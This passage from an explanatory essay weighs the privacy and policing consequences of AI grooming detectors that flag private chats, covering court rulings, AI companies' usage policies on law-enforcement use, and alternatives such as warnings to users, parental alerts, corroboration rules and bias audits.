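In 2022 Bexar County deputies in Texas stopped Alek Schott at the Border Patrol's request, after he had driven from Houston to a town near the border, stayed overnight and started back. They held him for over an hour and found nothing. A jury ruled against the county on 28 September 2026, which Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff's Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026) presents as a defeat for surveillance-driven stops. But according to Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked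 traffic stop case*, the verdict centred on evidence that Schott had not committed the alleged traffic offence, drifting out of his lane, and that the stop followed a county policy or custom. This limits the verdict's reach, because under *Whren* Schott might have lost if he had committed the offence.

Courts have been stricter about opening private files. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images, because no Google employee had looked at them first. Other appeals courts have disagreed. Where *Wilson* applies, human review by the company affects whether police need a warrant, as well as how many innocent people the company reports.

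### What developers allow

AI companies also restrict police use through their terms of service. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid using personal traits or profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime, which closely follows the EU's ban. They also forbid automating high-stakes law enforcement decisions without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy is stricter, prohibiting predictive policing, tracking people's communications without their consent, and any law enforcement application that impairs civil liberties. A police force that used Claude to scan private chats for groomers would probably violate that policy.

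Neither policy stops the company from reporting its own users. The restrictions are also contractual, so someone whom police wrongly investigate can't easily enforce them. Anthropic has also said it may adjust its restrictions for some government customers. Enforcement is hardest with models that anyone can download, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. If a police force runs that model on its own computers, OpenAI can't see what text officers give it or what they do with the answers.

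### Alternatives to a police report

Chehbouni and colleagues would prefer the detector to warn the user. A wrong warning does far less harm than a police visit, so the threshold formula allows warnings on weaker evidence. A warning also leaves the decision to report with the user, who knows the other participant. The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that a groomed child often trusts the abuser and may ignore the message. At the precision in the earlier worked example, users would also see about 128 wrong warnings for each correct one, and many would probably learn to dismiss them.

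Alerting a parent or guardian could help a child who doesn't recognise the danger, but Chehbouni and colleagues say it would undoubtedly infringe the victim's privacy. An alert could also reveal that a teenager is gay, or go to a parent who is the abuser. In 2021, Apple planned a Messages feature that would alert parents if a young child viewed or sent a nude image. Critics warned that this could endanger LGBTQ children, and Apple released the feature without the alerts. A social worker might handle such information more carefully than an angry parent. But many social workers must report suspected abuse to the authorities, so the case could still reach the police, and somebody would have to pay for enough social workers to read the flagged chats.

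If the detector mistakes a conversation between two adults for one between an adult and a child, a warning would only puzzle them, and an alert to a third party would expose their private messages for no benefit.

Police could instead treat a flag only as a lead and require independent evidence before acting against anyone. Many supporters and critics could accept this in principle. But the maker of the software that led to Angela Lipps's wrongful arrest had called for such evidence, and police arrested her anyway. Vagle argues that AI tools encourage officers to rely on the output instead of their own judgment, and that telling them to corroborate it does little to change this.

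Blueprint for Free Speech's *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law* cites a Wired report that US policies against using a face match as the sole basis for enforcement vanished from public view soon after President Trump's second term began. Policing Insight describes research showing that some American police forces have strict policies on when technology may replace an officer's discretion, while others have none.

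A useful rule would have to define "independent" evidence. A verified age or a statement from the child would add new facts, while a second officer reading the same chat would only be checking the classifier's work. Gathering new evidence can be intrusive, as it was when San Francisco police searched a father's entire Google account before clearing him. The rule therefore works best if police start with the least intrusive check that could clear the person, such as confirming that both participants are adults.

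Nobody can tell whether a detector treats people unequally, and publishing error rates by group would address that. The EU's July 2026 regulation removed one obstacle by letting more developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as people's race or sexual orientation, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They would still need enough innocent chats from each group, and a company could choose test chats that make its detector look good.

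Publication also doesn't oblige anyone to act on the results. A police force could report that its detector wrongly flags one group five times as often as others and keep using it. In *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, Laperruque therefore calls for, at a minimum, independent review and continuing checks of police AI tools, and suggests that pausing their purchase and use may be best. Review would be stronger than publication if the reviewers could block a tool, but they would need access to police data, which agencies such as the Border Patrol have fought to keep secret.
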